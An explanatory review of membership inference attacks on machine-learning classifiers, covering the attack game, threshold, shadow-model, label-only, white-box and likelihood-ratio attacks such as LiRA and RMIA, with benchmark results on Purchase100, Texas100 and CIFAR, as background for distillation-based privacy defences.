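# Membership Inference Attacks and Distillation Defences That Need No Public Data

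## What membership inference is and what the defender needs

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict how cancer patients will react to a drug, using only records of people with cancer. The model's inputs are physical measurements, which need not mention cancer. But an attacker who has one person's measurements, and can work out that the person's record was in the training data, learns that the person was diagnosed with cancer. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (Chourasia, Enkhtaivan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to explain the danger.

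Models also reveal things about people whose records were not in their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which brought the attack to machine learning, gives the example of a model that uncovers a link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone who learns of the link can apply it to anyone with the trait. The model's creator cannot prevent this, because a working model must hold for the wider population. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

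Membership inference was studied in genomics before it was studied in machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that they could tell whether a mixture of many people's DNA included a particular person's, even when that person supplied less than 0.1% of it. At hundreds of thousands of points in the genome where people commonly differ, they checked whether the person's genetic variants were closer to the average of the mixture or to the average of a reference population. Each comparison reveals almost nothing on its own, but together they show whether the person's DNA is in the mixture. A medical study could therefore expose its participants even if it published only averages, and *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* records that the US National Institutes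 of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to such data as a result. A trained model is also a kind of summary of many people's records. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group membership inference with attacks that reconstruct or extract training data, as threats that use a model to learn about the data it was trained on.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it out roughly as follows:

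1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and also knows the size of the training set and the population it came from.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

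Blind guessing wins half the time. The attacker's *advantage* is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so an attacker who wins 60% of games has an advantage of 0.2. The advantage also equals the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly identifies) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker calls members).

The record comes from the same population whichever way the coin lands, so the record alone carries no information about the coin. Yeom and colleagues prove that any advantage must therefore come from access to the model. In practice, an evaluator can easily break this condition by drawing members and non-members from different populations. If the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, an attack could score well by recognising the hospital.

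Versions of the game differ in how the record is chosen and which risk they measure. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, require that the fresh record not already be in the training set, whereas Yeom and colleagues allow that rare coincidence. In *Why Train More?* (2023), the attacker chooses a record first, and a coin flip decides whether the challenger adds it to the training set before training begins. That version measures a more severe risk. As Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK*, a randomly drawn record gives the risk to an average person, while an attacker who may choose will pick an outlier, such as a patient so unusual that the model would probably misclassify the record unless it had trained on it. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines separate games for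 the average record, for one fixed model, for one fixed record and for the worst case. Salem and colleagues also distinguish the membership of a record from the membership of a person, who may have contributed several records. For a patient with five hospital stays, the basic game counts only one of five chances of exposure.

### What the attacker sees and already knows

For each input, a classifier computes a confidence vector, which lists one probability per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. An attacker has *black-box* access whether a service returns only the label or the whole vector. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model itself, including all its parameters. Salem and colleagues note that installing a model on users' devices gives a malicious user white-box access.

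Hiding the confidence vector helps less than one might expect. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that make many slight alterations to a record and check whether the predicted label changes. A label that stays the same through many alterations is a sign of high confidence, so the attacker indirectly recovers what the service withheld. These attacks did about as well as earlier ones that used confidence vectors; on data other than images, with 10,000 queries, they came within four percentage points. However, they need many queries, and *OSLO* (2024) adds that they struggle to identify members without also wrongly flagging many non-members.

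The evidence on white-box access is less settled. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) attacked a publicly available DenseNet image classifier. Their attack accuracy was 54.5% from the model's outputs and 74.3% with its parameters. The gain came from gradients, which show how each parameter would have to change for the model to fit a given record better. Training pushes these gradients towards zero for members. Against AlexNet, an older design, the same approach raised accuracy only from 74.6% to about 75.2%. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derives an optimal attack for an idealised setting. This attack depends on the model only through its loss on the record (a measure of error, explained below), so the parameters add nothing. The two findings can both be right, because Nasr and colleagues compared particular attacks rather than the best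 possible one, and did so outside that idealised setting. Someone who plans to hand over the model file should still test it with white-box attacks.

The attacker also has at least the record in question, usually with its true label. Most attacks further assume some other data from a similar population, with which the attacker can train shadow models (imitations of the target model whose members the attacker knows). Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who already knows half of the members, for instance 5,000 of the 10,000 hospital records behind one target model, and tries to identify the rest. Chourasia and colleagues also test their defence against an attacker who knows some of the members. A hospital that supplied half of a shared dataset would have this knowledge, and shadow models let an outsider approximate it. Shokri and colleagues, by contrast, started with no data. They made synthetic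 records by querying the target model, a classifier of shoppers built with Google's prediction service, and their attack still reached 90% accuracy.

### How a classifier trains, and the generalisation gap

A neural-network classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit, and a step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of records, computes which change to the parameters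 would lower the loss on them, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction.

The developer wants low loss on future records. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* that nobody can compute this loss, because nobody knows the true distribution of the data, so training minimises the average loss on the records at hand. Carlini and colleagues observe that any large enough network will eventually classify all of its training data correctly, and that the hard part is doing well on data it has not trained on. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. One model that Shokri and colleagues trained on hospital records got 66% right on its training data and 51% on other records, a gap of 15 points. A wide gap means that the model behaves differently on members, and an attacker can exploit that difference.

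### Knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of a large model, or of a group of models, in one small enough to deploy. They trained the large model (the teacher), then trained a small one (the student) to reproduce its outputs. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces the principle to earlier work by Bucilă and colleagues.

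The student learns from soft labels, meaning the teacher's full confidence vectors. An ordinary label says only that a picture shows a BMW. The teacher's vector also says that the picture is a little like a garbage truck and hardly at all like a carrot, and these small probabilities show how the teacher generalises. The trouble is that a confident teacher makes them so small that they barely affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

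probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Take a teacher whose logits for three classes are 6, 2 and 0:

| Temperature | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| 20 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 |

Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, but at a temperature of 4 the student gets a usable signal about classes B and C. The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to a temperature of 1 after training. Hinton and colleagues found that when true labels are available, adding a second, lightly weighted loss term for them works better.

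On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they tuned a single parameter on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in that set. It had learned about 3s from the soft labels on the other digits. This is a little worrying for anyone who hopes to use distillation for privacy, because soft labels can convey information about data the student never sees.

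Hinton and colleagues could teach the student with either the original training set or separate unlabelled data, and reported that the original set worked well. Defenders have to choose this data more carefully. They use distillation to distance the released model from the private records rather than to compress a model, and the teacher and student usually have the same architecture.

### The benchmark datasets

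Most of the experiments on these defences use the same few datasets. Shokri and colleagues prepared the two tabular ones.

| Dataset | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 197,324 shoppers; 600 yes/no features, one per product | Predict which of 100 shopping styles the customer has |
| Texas100 | 67,330 hospital stays; 6,170 yes/no features | Predict which of 100 common procedures the patient underwent |
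| CIFAR10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels | Name the object, from 10 classes |
| CIFAR100 | 60,000 images in the same format | Name the object, from 100 classes |

Purchase100 comes from a Kaggle competition, and its shopping styles are clusters that Shokri and colleagues computed from the purchases. Texas100 comes from discharge data that the Texas health department released for 2006 to 2009. Its features cover causes of injury, diagnoses and general details such as age, sex and race. (Chourasia and colleagues list "genetic information" among them, apparently a misreading of "generic information" in the original description.) The CIFAR images are not sensitive, but researchers use them because they already know well how image classifiers behave on them.

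Texas100 is the closest of the four datasets to the hospital in the opening example, but it gives the defender spare data that a real hospital seldom has. Shokri and colleagues trained their target models on 10,000 records, which left over more than 57,000 similar ones.

### The defender's task

The defender has private records and wants to release a classifier trained on them alone. The classifier should be accurate on new cases, and it should treat a person whose record was in the training data (a member) much as it would have if that record had been left out. Nasr and colleagues define privacy loss as whatever an attacker can learn about the training records from this model but could not have learned from another model trained on different data from the same population.

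Conventional security does not prevent membership inference. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the stored records, and access control limits who may query the model, but neither changes what the model's answers contain. The attacker may be a doctor with a login or a paying customer, sending the kind of query the service is meant to answer. Capping the number of queries also helps little, since some of Shokri and colleagues' attacks need only one query to the target model for each person tested. Hu and colleagues cite a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that classes a successful attack as a violation of confidentiality, and data-protection law may also apply.

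The protection has to come from the training itself. One way is differential privacy, which formally limits how much any single record can influence the model. Another is distillation, which in its best-known form trains the student only on the teacher's soft labels for a separate reference dataset. Chourasia and colleagues note that such data is scarce in medicine and finance, so a defender there must either generate the student's training data or take it from the private records.

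## How overfitting reveals training records

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, and lowers it on other records only to the extent that they resemble the training records. The trained model therefore tends to be more confident about a member (a record it was trained on) than about a comparable non-member, so its loss on the member tends to be lower.

A member's gradient is also usually smaller than a non-member's. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit equals that class's probability minus one. The slope is −0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and −0.01 at 0.99, so a record that the model already fits well has little effect on the parameter updates. A member also tends to lie further from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes, because changing a confident prediction takes a larger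 change to the input.

These differences grow during training. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) plotted a rescaled version of a CIFAR10 classifier's confidence on members and non-members of its training set at several points in training. The two distributions moved apart as the generalisation gap widened.

### The gap attack

The simplest attack ignores confidence and asks only whether the model gets the record right. If it does, the attacker calls the record a member; if not, a non-member. The true-positive rate is then the share of members that the model classifies correctly, which is the training accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it classifies correctly, which is the test accuracy. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it equals the generalisation gap. With equal numbers of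 members and non-members:

attack accuracy = ½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = 50% + ½ × generalisation gap

Yeom and colleagues prove a more general version. Their attacker answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the record's loss divided by the largest possible loss, *B*. The attacker's advantage is then the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by *B*. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, this becomes the gap attack. The proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so any classifier with a generalisation gap leaks information about membership.

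In *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained an undefended Purchase100 classifier that correctly classified 99.98% of its training records and 83.2% of its test records. That 16.78-point gap gives the gap attack an accuracy of about 58.4%. The best single-query attack they tried reached 67.3%, about twice as far above the 50% expected from guessing. The table gives the same comparison for their other two undefended models, with the gap attack's accuracy computed from the formula.

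| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Best single-query attack | Best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 99.98% | 83.2% | 58.4% | 67.3% | 65.8% |
| Texas100 | 79.3% | 52.3% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR100 | 99.98% | 77.0% | 61.5% | 74.8% | 69.9% |

The gap attack achieves most of the best attack's advantage over random guessing on Texas100, but less than half of it on CIFAR100. It wrongly labels every correctly classified non-member as a member, and on Purchase100 that is 83.2% of non-members. A correct prediction from the Purchase100 model is therefore very weak evidence of membership, although an incorrect one almost proves that the record is a non-member.

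The gap attack still gives a defender a lower bound on attack accuracy. It uses only the predicted label, so a defence that disguises the confidence vector without changing that label cannot affect it. MemGuard, which adds noise to the vector but keeps the label, reportedly held attack accuracy to 50.3% on a Texas100 model. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, ran the gap attack on a model with the same defence and reached 74.2% accuracy.

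### Thresholds on the confidence vector

An attacker who sees the confidence vector can do better by measuring the model's loss, which is how far its prediction is from the true label. Yeom and colleagues tested an attack that calls a record a member if its loss is below the model's average training loss, a number that developers often publish. The attack needs one query and no training. On CIFAR10, its precision (the share of records it called members that really were members) was 69.4%, compared with 72% to 74% for the much more resource-intensive attack by Shokri and colleagues. On CIFAR100, it was 87.4%, compared with more than 99%. Both attacks found over 99% of the members.

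Setting a threshold on the model's confidence in the correct class is equivalent to setting one on its loss, since the confidence determines the loss. Song and Mittal improved this attack by giving each class its own threshold, because a model may be more confident about some classes than others, for instance if it has seen more examples of them. The attacker trains a shadow model and chooses the threshold for each class that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members. On an undefended Texas100 model, this raised the attack accuracy from 64.7% to 67.8%.

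Another option is to measure how spread out the vector is. If *F*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i*, the entropy is

−Σᵢ *F*ᵢ log *F*ᵢ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Members tend to have low entropy. The trouble is that the formula does not contain the true label, so a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer, although a confident mistake is strong evidence that the record is a non-member. Song and Mittal therefore proposed a modified entropy, where *y* is the correct class:

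−(1 − *F*ᵧ) log *F*ᵧ − Σᵢ≠ᵧ *F*ᵢ log(1 − *F*ᵢ)

Modified entropy falls as the correct class gains probability and rises as any wrong class does. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ordinary entropy is 0.39 whichever class is correct. The modified entropy is 0.016 if the first class is correct and 4.9 if the second is. An attacker who treats records with low modified entropy as members would label this record a member in the first case and a non-member in the second.

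The correction matters most for models that make many mistakes. On Texas100, ordinary entropy gave an attack accuracy of 60.2%, below the gap attack's 64.4%, while modified entropy gave 67.7%. Modified entropy did no better than a plain confidence threshold on Texas100, Purchase100 or CIFAR100, but it did better on a small dataset of people's location check-ins, with 78.1% against 76.3%.

### Shadow models

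Shokri and colleagues did not choose a statistic by hand. They trained a classifier to recognise members from the whole confidence vector:

1. The attacker gathers records similar to the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target model.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the resulting vectors "in", then queries it with an equal number of other records and labels those vectors "out".
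4. For each class, the attacker trains an attack model to tell "in" vectors from "out" vectors.
5. The attacker queries the target model with the record in question and gives the resulting vector to the attack model for that record's class.

The number of shadow models ranged from 10 for Texas100 to 100 for the CIFAR datasets. Against a Purchase100 model trained by Google's service, the attack had a precision of 93.5% and found 99.4% of the members. Against a Texas100 model from the same service, overall precision was 65.7%, but it exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

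The attack still works when the shadow data are imperfect. When Shokri and colleagues replaced 10% of the features in their location data with random values, precision fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. Synthetic shopping records, built by drawing each feature independently at its usual frequency, still gave a precision of 79.5% on Purchase100. An attacker with no data can start from a random record, change a few features at a time and keep the changes that make the target model more confident in a chosen class. This took about 156 queries per synthetic record. Shokri and colleagues claim 90% accuracy for this attack, but that figure is its precision. The attack found only 53% of the members, which gives an overall accuracy of about 73%.

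*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed on eight datasets that the attack still works with only one shadow model, without knowledge of the target model's structure, and with shadow data from a different distribution. A defender therefore gets little protection from keeping the architecture secret or from holding data that nobody else has.

A trained attack model is not always stronger than a threshold attack. On Song and Mittal's Texas100 model, a neural network that used the confidence vector and the true label reached 63.0%, slightly below the gap attack. They attribute such results to poor settings, such as the wrong number of layers or learning rate. A defence tested only against a neural-network attack may therefore look effective because the attack was badly tuned.

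### Attacks that use only labels

An attacker who receives only labels can estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* uses HopSkipJump, an algorithm designed to fool classifiers. It starts from a random input that the model puts in a different class from the record's own, then queries the model repeatedly to move along the boundary towards the record. If the shortest distance it finds is above a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. The attacker can also estimate the distance by adding random noise to the record many times and counting how often the model still gives the correct label. For images, the attacker can also submit shifted, rotated or flipped copies and count how many the model gets right, because developers often train on such copies to improve accuracy.

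*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) confirmed the assumption behind the distance measurements, that changing a member's label typically takes a larger alteration than changing a non-member's. The measurements are less reliable. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that the result depends so much on the random starting image that two runs can give opposite verdicts on the same record. The usual version of HopSkipJump failed to find the best boundary point for more than half of the records. A version that first searches towards every other class, then continues with the nearest, succeeded for almost all. It also identified more members at low false-positive rates, so tests with the usual version probably understate the risk.

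The label-only attacks that Tang and colleagues ran came within 1.5 points of the best single-query attack on Purchase100 and Texas100, and within five points on CIFAR100.

### Attacks that use gradients

Nasr and colleagues' white-box attack trains a neural network to distinguish members' gradients from non-members'. They also tried giving the network the outputs of the target model's internal layers, but these worked no better than the final outputs alone.

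Gradients raised the attack accuracy on the public DenseNet by almost 20 points, but most of that improvement disappears when the comparison is with a better black-box attack. Song and Mittal obtained the same kinds of models and ran their threshold attacks on them:

| Attack accuracy | Purchase100 | Texas100 | CIFAR100 (DenseNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 59.5% | 64.4% | 58.5% |
| Entropy | 65.7% | 60.2% | 73.3% |
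| Confidence | 67.1% | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| Modified entropy | 67.1% | 67.7% | 73.6% |
| Neural network on confidence vectors | 67.6% | 63.0% | 67.7% |
| Neural network with gradients (white-box) | 73.4% | 68.3% | 74.3% |

The neural network attack on the DenseNet's confidence vectors is listed at 67.7%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reported 54.5%. On Texas100 and CIFAR100, the white-box attack is less than one percentage point better than a confidence threshold that anyone with query access could apply. On Purchase100, it is almost six points better than any black-box attack.

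### How much overfitting explains

The gap attack proves that a generalisation gap is enough for leakage, and experiments show that leakage usually rises with the gap. Shokri and colleagues divided the same shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes and trained a model on each version. The gap grew from 1.5 to 34 points, and the attack's precision rose from 50.5% to 93.5%. However, adding classes also lengthens the confidence vector, which gives the attacker more information. Song and Mittal held the model fixed and compared the 100 classes of Texas100. They found a correlation of 0.94 between a class's generalisation gap and its members' average risk.

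But the gap between training and test accuracy does not reliably predict how much different kinds of model leak. One of the Purchase100 models that Shokri and colleagues trained with Amazon's service had a gap of about 50 points, while the Google model had a gap of 34 points. The Google model still leaked more: the attack's median precision across classes was 94% on it and 84% on the Amazon model.

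Khalil and colleagues report an even clearer case, in which they trained a CIFAR10 classifier with label smoothing. This technique replaces each ordinary label with one that gives a little probability to every other class. The gap barely changed, from 12.1 points to 13.5, while the attacker's advantage rose from 22% to 37%. They suggest that smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's predictions on its training records. Distillation also trains a model on softened labels, so a defender cannot assume that softening labels is enough to hide members.

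Yeom and colleagues show that a model can leak without any gap if its training is sabotaged. Their corrupt training algorithm uses secret keys to turn each training record into a few meaningless inputs with meaningless labels, and adds these to the training data. An attacker who has the keys derives the same inputs from a person's record and checks whether the model returns the planted labels. With three keys per model, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, once the networks were large enough. The larger MNIST models had a gap of less than two points. The sabotage lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.7 points, so an organisation that trains with someone else's closed software might not notice it.

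### Outliers in models that generalise well

Honest training can also expose people when the average gap between training and test performance is small. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) describes an attack that targets only outliers, the records likely to have a unique influence on the model. For each outlier, the attacker trains some shadow models with the record and others without it, then checks which group the target model more closely resembles. The attack identified training records even when models behaved much the same on training and test data overall. The likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues makes a similar comparison.

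Outliers are exposed because the training data contains no similar records. If a hospital has hundreds of patients with ordinary pneumonia, leaving one out hardly changes what the model predicts for that patient, because it can learn from the others, which it can't do for a patient with a unique combination of diagnoses. When Song and Mittal removed individual records from Texas100 and retrained the model, the records their attack could identify most confidently tended to be the ones whose removal changed the model's prediction most.

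Khalil and colleagues studied which records stay exposed after a developer has dealt with overfitting. They attacked models trained on Purchase100 and CIFAR10, using thresholds on loss and entropy. After comparing several ways to reduce overfitting, they chose the CIFAR10 model that generalised best, a DenseNet trained with a penalty on large parameters and with a quarter of its units randomly switched off at each step. These measures raised its test accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8%, but only reduced the attacker's advantage from 22.1% to 15.4%.

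They then picked out the members whose loss was lower than that of 99% of non-members. In a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representations, these images lay mostly at the edges of their class's cluster. They included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large sky and a horse with a rider. The researchers also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the pixels behind a prediction. In typical images it highlighted the object, but in the exposed ones it often highlighted something incidental, such as the net, a car's rear light or the people riding on a truck. The model had apparently learned to recognise these images by details that don't indicate their class.

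This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. The model said to have generalised had a training accuracy of 99.85%, about eight points above its test accuracy. The gap attack alone would therefore have an advantage of about 8%, more than half of the 15.4% that Khalil and colleagues wanted to explain without overfitting. Their account of the exposed images rests on maps and a small selection of pictures. They also suggest at one point that noisy images may resist the attack, but in the conclusion they list noisy images among the vulnerable ones.

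Khalil and colleagues selected the records using a single loss threshold, which doesn't adjust for how hard each record is to predict. Suppose a model would have a loss of 5 on a very unusual patient's record without training on it, and training reduced that loss to 0.5. The threshold would miss this large effect because plenty of non-members have a loss below 0.5. An attack that compares models trained with and without the record could detect it. The outliers they found may therefore be only some of the records at risk.

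One remedy Khalil and colleagues propose is to remove the exposed records and retrain. In a hospital this would mean dropping the rare cases, which may be the most important ones to train on. The researchers cite work by Feldman (2020) showing that some memorisation of rare examples may be necessary for the best accuracy. They also leave open whether retraining without these records would create new risks.

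## Measuring the risk to individual records

Accuracy does not distinguish an attack that exposes some patients with certainty from one that exposes nobody with any confidence. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members of a hospital's training data and 1,000 non-members. One attack identifies 100 of the members with certainty and calls everyone else a non-member. It is right about those 100 members and all 1,000 non-members, so its accuracy is 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%. Another attack has a slight edge on every record and guesses correctly for 55% of members and 55% of non-members. Its accuracy is also 55%, but it labels 450 non-members as members along with 550 real members, so the label is weak evidence about any one person.

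Attackers usually want to find out which records were in the training data, but the loss-threshold attack can be much better at identifying records that were not. Carlini and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, and it was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member.

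### True positives at a low false-positive rate

Most attacks give each record a score and label it a member if the score passes a threshold. A more lenient threshold correctly identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC has the same fault as accuracy. It weights all false-positive rates equally, so half the weight goes to thresholds at which the attack misclassifies more than half of all non-members. Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing the curve on logarithmic scales to make the low rates visible, and reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1%.

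This measure separates the two attacks in the opening example. The attack that is certain about 100 members has a TPR of 10% with no false positives. The attack with a slight edge has an FPR of 45%, and the attacker could reduce that to 0.1% only by acting on one accusation in 450, chosen at random. The TPR would then be 0.12%, barely better than guessing.

Carlini and colleagues re-ran older attacks and compared them with their own likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA):

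| Attack | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR100 accuracy | CIFAR100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural network trained on shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Modified entropy, one threshold per class | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

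The attack on outliers has the lowest accuracy because it makes no confident guess about most records. But at a low false-positive rate, it beats all the other older attacks in the table on both datasets.

A low FPR matters most when members are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, an attack with a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% correctly identifies 84 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so its precision is only 46%. If half of the people were members, its precision would be 99%. An attacker who already suspects that someone attended a particular hospital is closer to the second case.

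### How LiRA works

LiRA compares two hypotheses, that the target model trained on the record and that it did not. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the highest TPR at any given FPR comes from dividing the likelihood of the observation under one hypothesis by its likelihood under the other and setting a threshold on the ratio. Nobody can compute the probability of a whole neural network under either hypothesis, so LiRA applies the test to a single number, the model's confidence in the record's correct class.

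1. The attacker draws many random datasets from a similar population and trains a shadow model on each. Half of the datasets include the record and half do not.
2. The attacker asks each shadow model for its confidence *p* in the record's correct class and rescales it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the models that trained on the record (the IN models) and another to the values from the models that did not (the OUT models).
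4. The attacker queries the target model, rescales its confidence in the same way and calls the result *s*.
5. The attacker computes the height of each normal curve at *s* and divides the IN height by the OUT height. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

Confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so a normal curve fits them badly. Rescaling them gives values that can be any number and are roughly normal. When *p* is very close to 1, rounding errors make 1 − *p* unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues add up the probabilities of the other classes instead, which requires the full confidence vector.

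In a hypothetical example, the target model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of two patients' records. One patient has a rare combination of diagnoses, and the other has ordinary pneumonia.

| | Rare case | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| IN models: mean (standard deviation) | 3.0 (1.0) | 3.0 (1.0) |
| OUT models: mean (standard deviation) | −1.0 (1.2) | 2.8 (1.0) |
| Target model: log(0.95 / 0.05) | 2.94 | 2.94 |
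| Height of the IN curve at 2.94 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Height of the OUT curve at 2.94 | 0.0015 | 0.395 |
| Likelihood ratio | 266 | 1.01 |

Models trained without the rare case typically give it a confidence of about 27%, so a confidence of 95% is strong evidence that the record was in the training data. The same 95% is almost no evidence for the ordinary case, because models trained without it already give it about 94%. A loss threshold would classify both records the same way, since each has a loss of 0.05. An attacker can also use the likelihood ratio to update an earlier estimate. If they initially put the chance that the rare patient was a member at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 2.7:1, a probability of 73%.

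Most of LiRA's effectiveness comes from treating each record separately and from using the normal curves. On CIFAR10, a single loss threshold for all images had a TPR of 0.0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Using a separate threshold for each image raised the TPR to 1.7%, adding rescaling raised it to 1.9%, and adding the normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying flipped and shifted copies of each image, as some label-only attacks do, raised it to 8.4%. LiRA also works when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong. Against one publicly available classifier, using shadow models of a different size reduced the TPR only from 5% to 4%.

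### The online and offline versions

The procedure above is *online* LiRA. The attacker must know the record before training the IN models, and must train new models for each new batch of records. The attacker can still use one set of shadow models for a whole batch if each record appears in half of the training sets.

*Offline* LiRA uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It computes the probability that a model not trained on the record would be at least as confident as the target model. A small probability suggests membership. In the invented example, it is about 0.05% for the rare case and 44% for the ordinary one.

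Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version's TPR was at most a fifth lower than the online version's at an FPR of 0.1%. Other researchers have not reproduced this. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, obtained much weaker offline results even with the original code. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured a TPR of 10.3% online and 3.3% offline on CIFAR10. An auditor knows in advance which records to test, and so has little reason to use the offline version.

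Training the shadow models takes most of the computing time. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets and found little benefit beyond 64. With fewer than 64, they recommend estimating one standard deviation for all IN values and one for all OUT values, because there are too few models to estimate them reliably for each record. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, timed online LiRA with 256 shadow models on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The attack took 142 hours on CIFAR10 but only about three hours each on Purchase100 and Texas100, whose models are much smaller. Someone auditing a classifier of hospital records can therefore usually run the full attack.

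### Attacks that need fewer shadow models

The robust membership inference attack (RMIA), by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, uses other people's records as well as shadow models to test a record. It divides the target model's confidence in the record by the shadow models' average confidence in it. It computes the same ratio for many records from the population, none of which the target model trained on. The score is the share of these records whose ratio is lower than the tested record's, or lower by some chosen factor. If a patient's record has a higher ratio than 990 of 1,000 other people's records, its score is 0.99.

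This comparison requires only an average for each record, which a few shadow models can supply. With four shadow models on CIFAR10, offline RMIA had a TPR of 2.9% at an FPR of 0.01%, compared with 1.4% for online LiRA. With 254 shadow models and both attacks online, RMIA had 4.3% and LiRA 3.4%. RMIA also needs the comparison records, but 2,500 of them worked nearly as well as 25,000.

The Imitative attack needs fewer shadow models because it fits them to the target. Ordinary shadow models differ from one another for reasons unrelated to the tested record, and LiRA needs many of them to average out the differences. Du and colleagues instead train each new model to reproduce the target's confidence vectors on the attacker's own data, giving extra weight to the correct class and the most likely wrong one. In the offline version, that data excludes the tested record, so the imitating model shows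 how the target would treat the record if it were a non-member.

To imitate the treatment of members, the attack continues training each model with ordinary labels on the 100 records in each class on which the target has the lowest loss. These records stand in for the tested record when it is a member. The attack averages the OUT models' scores on the tested record, separately averages the IN models' scores on the stand-ins from its class, and checks which average is closer to the target's score. In the online version, the IN models train on the tested record itself.

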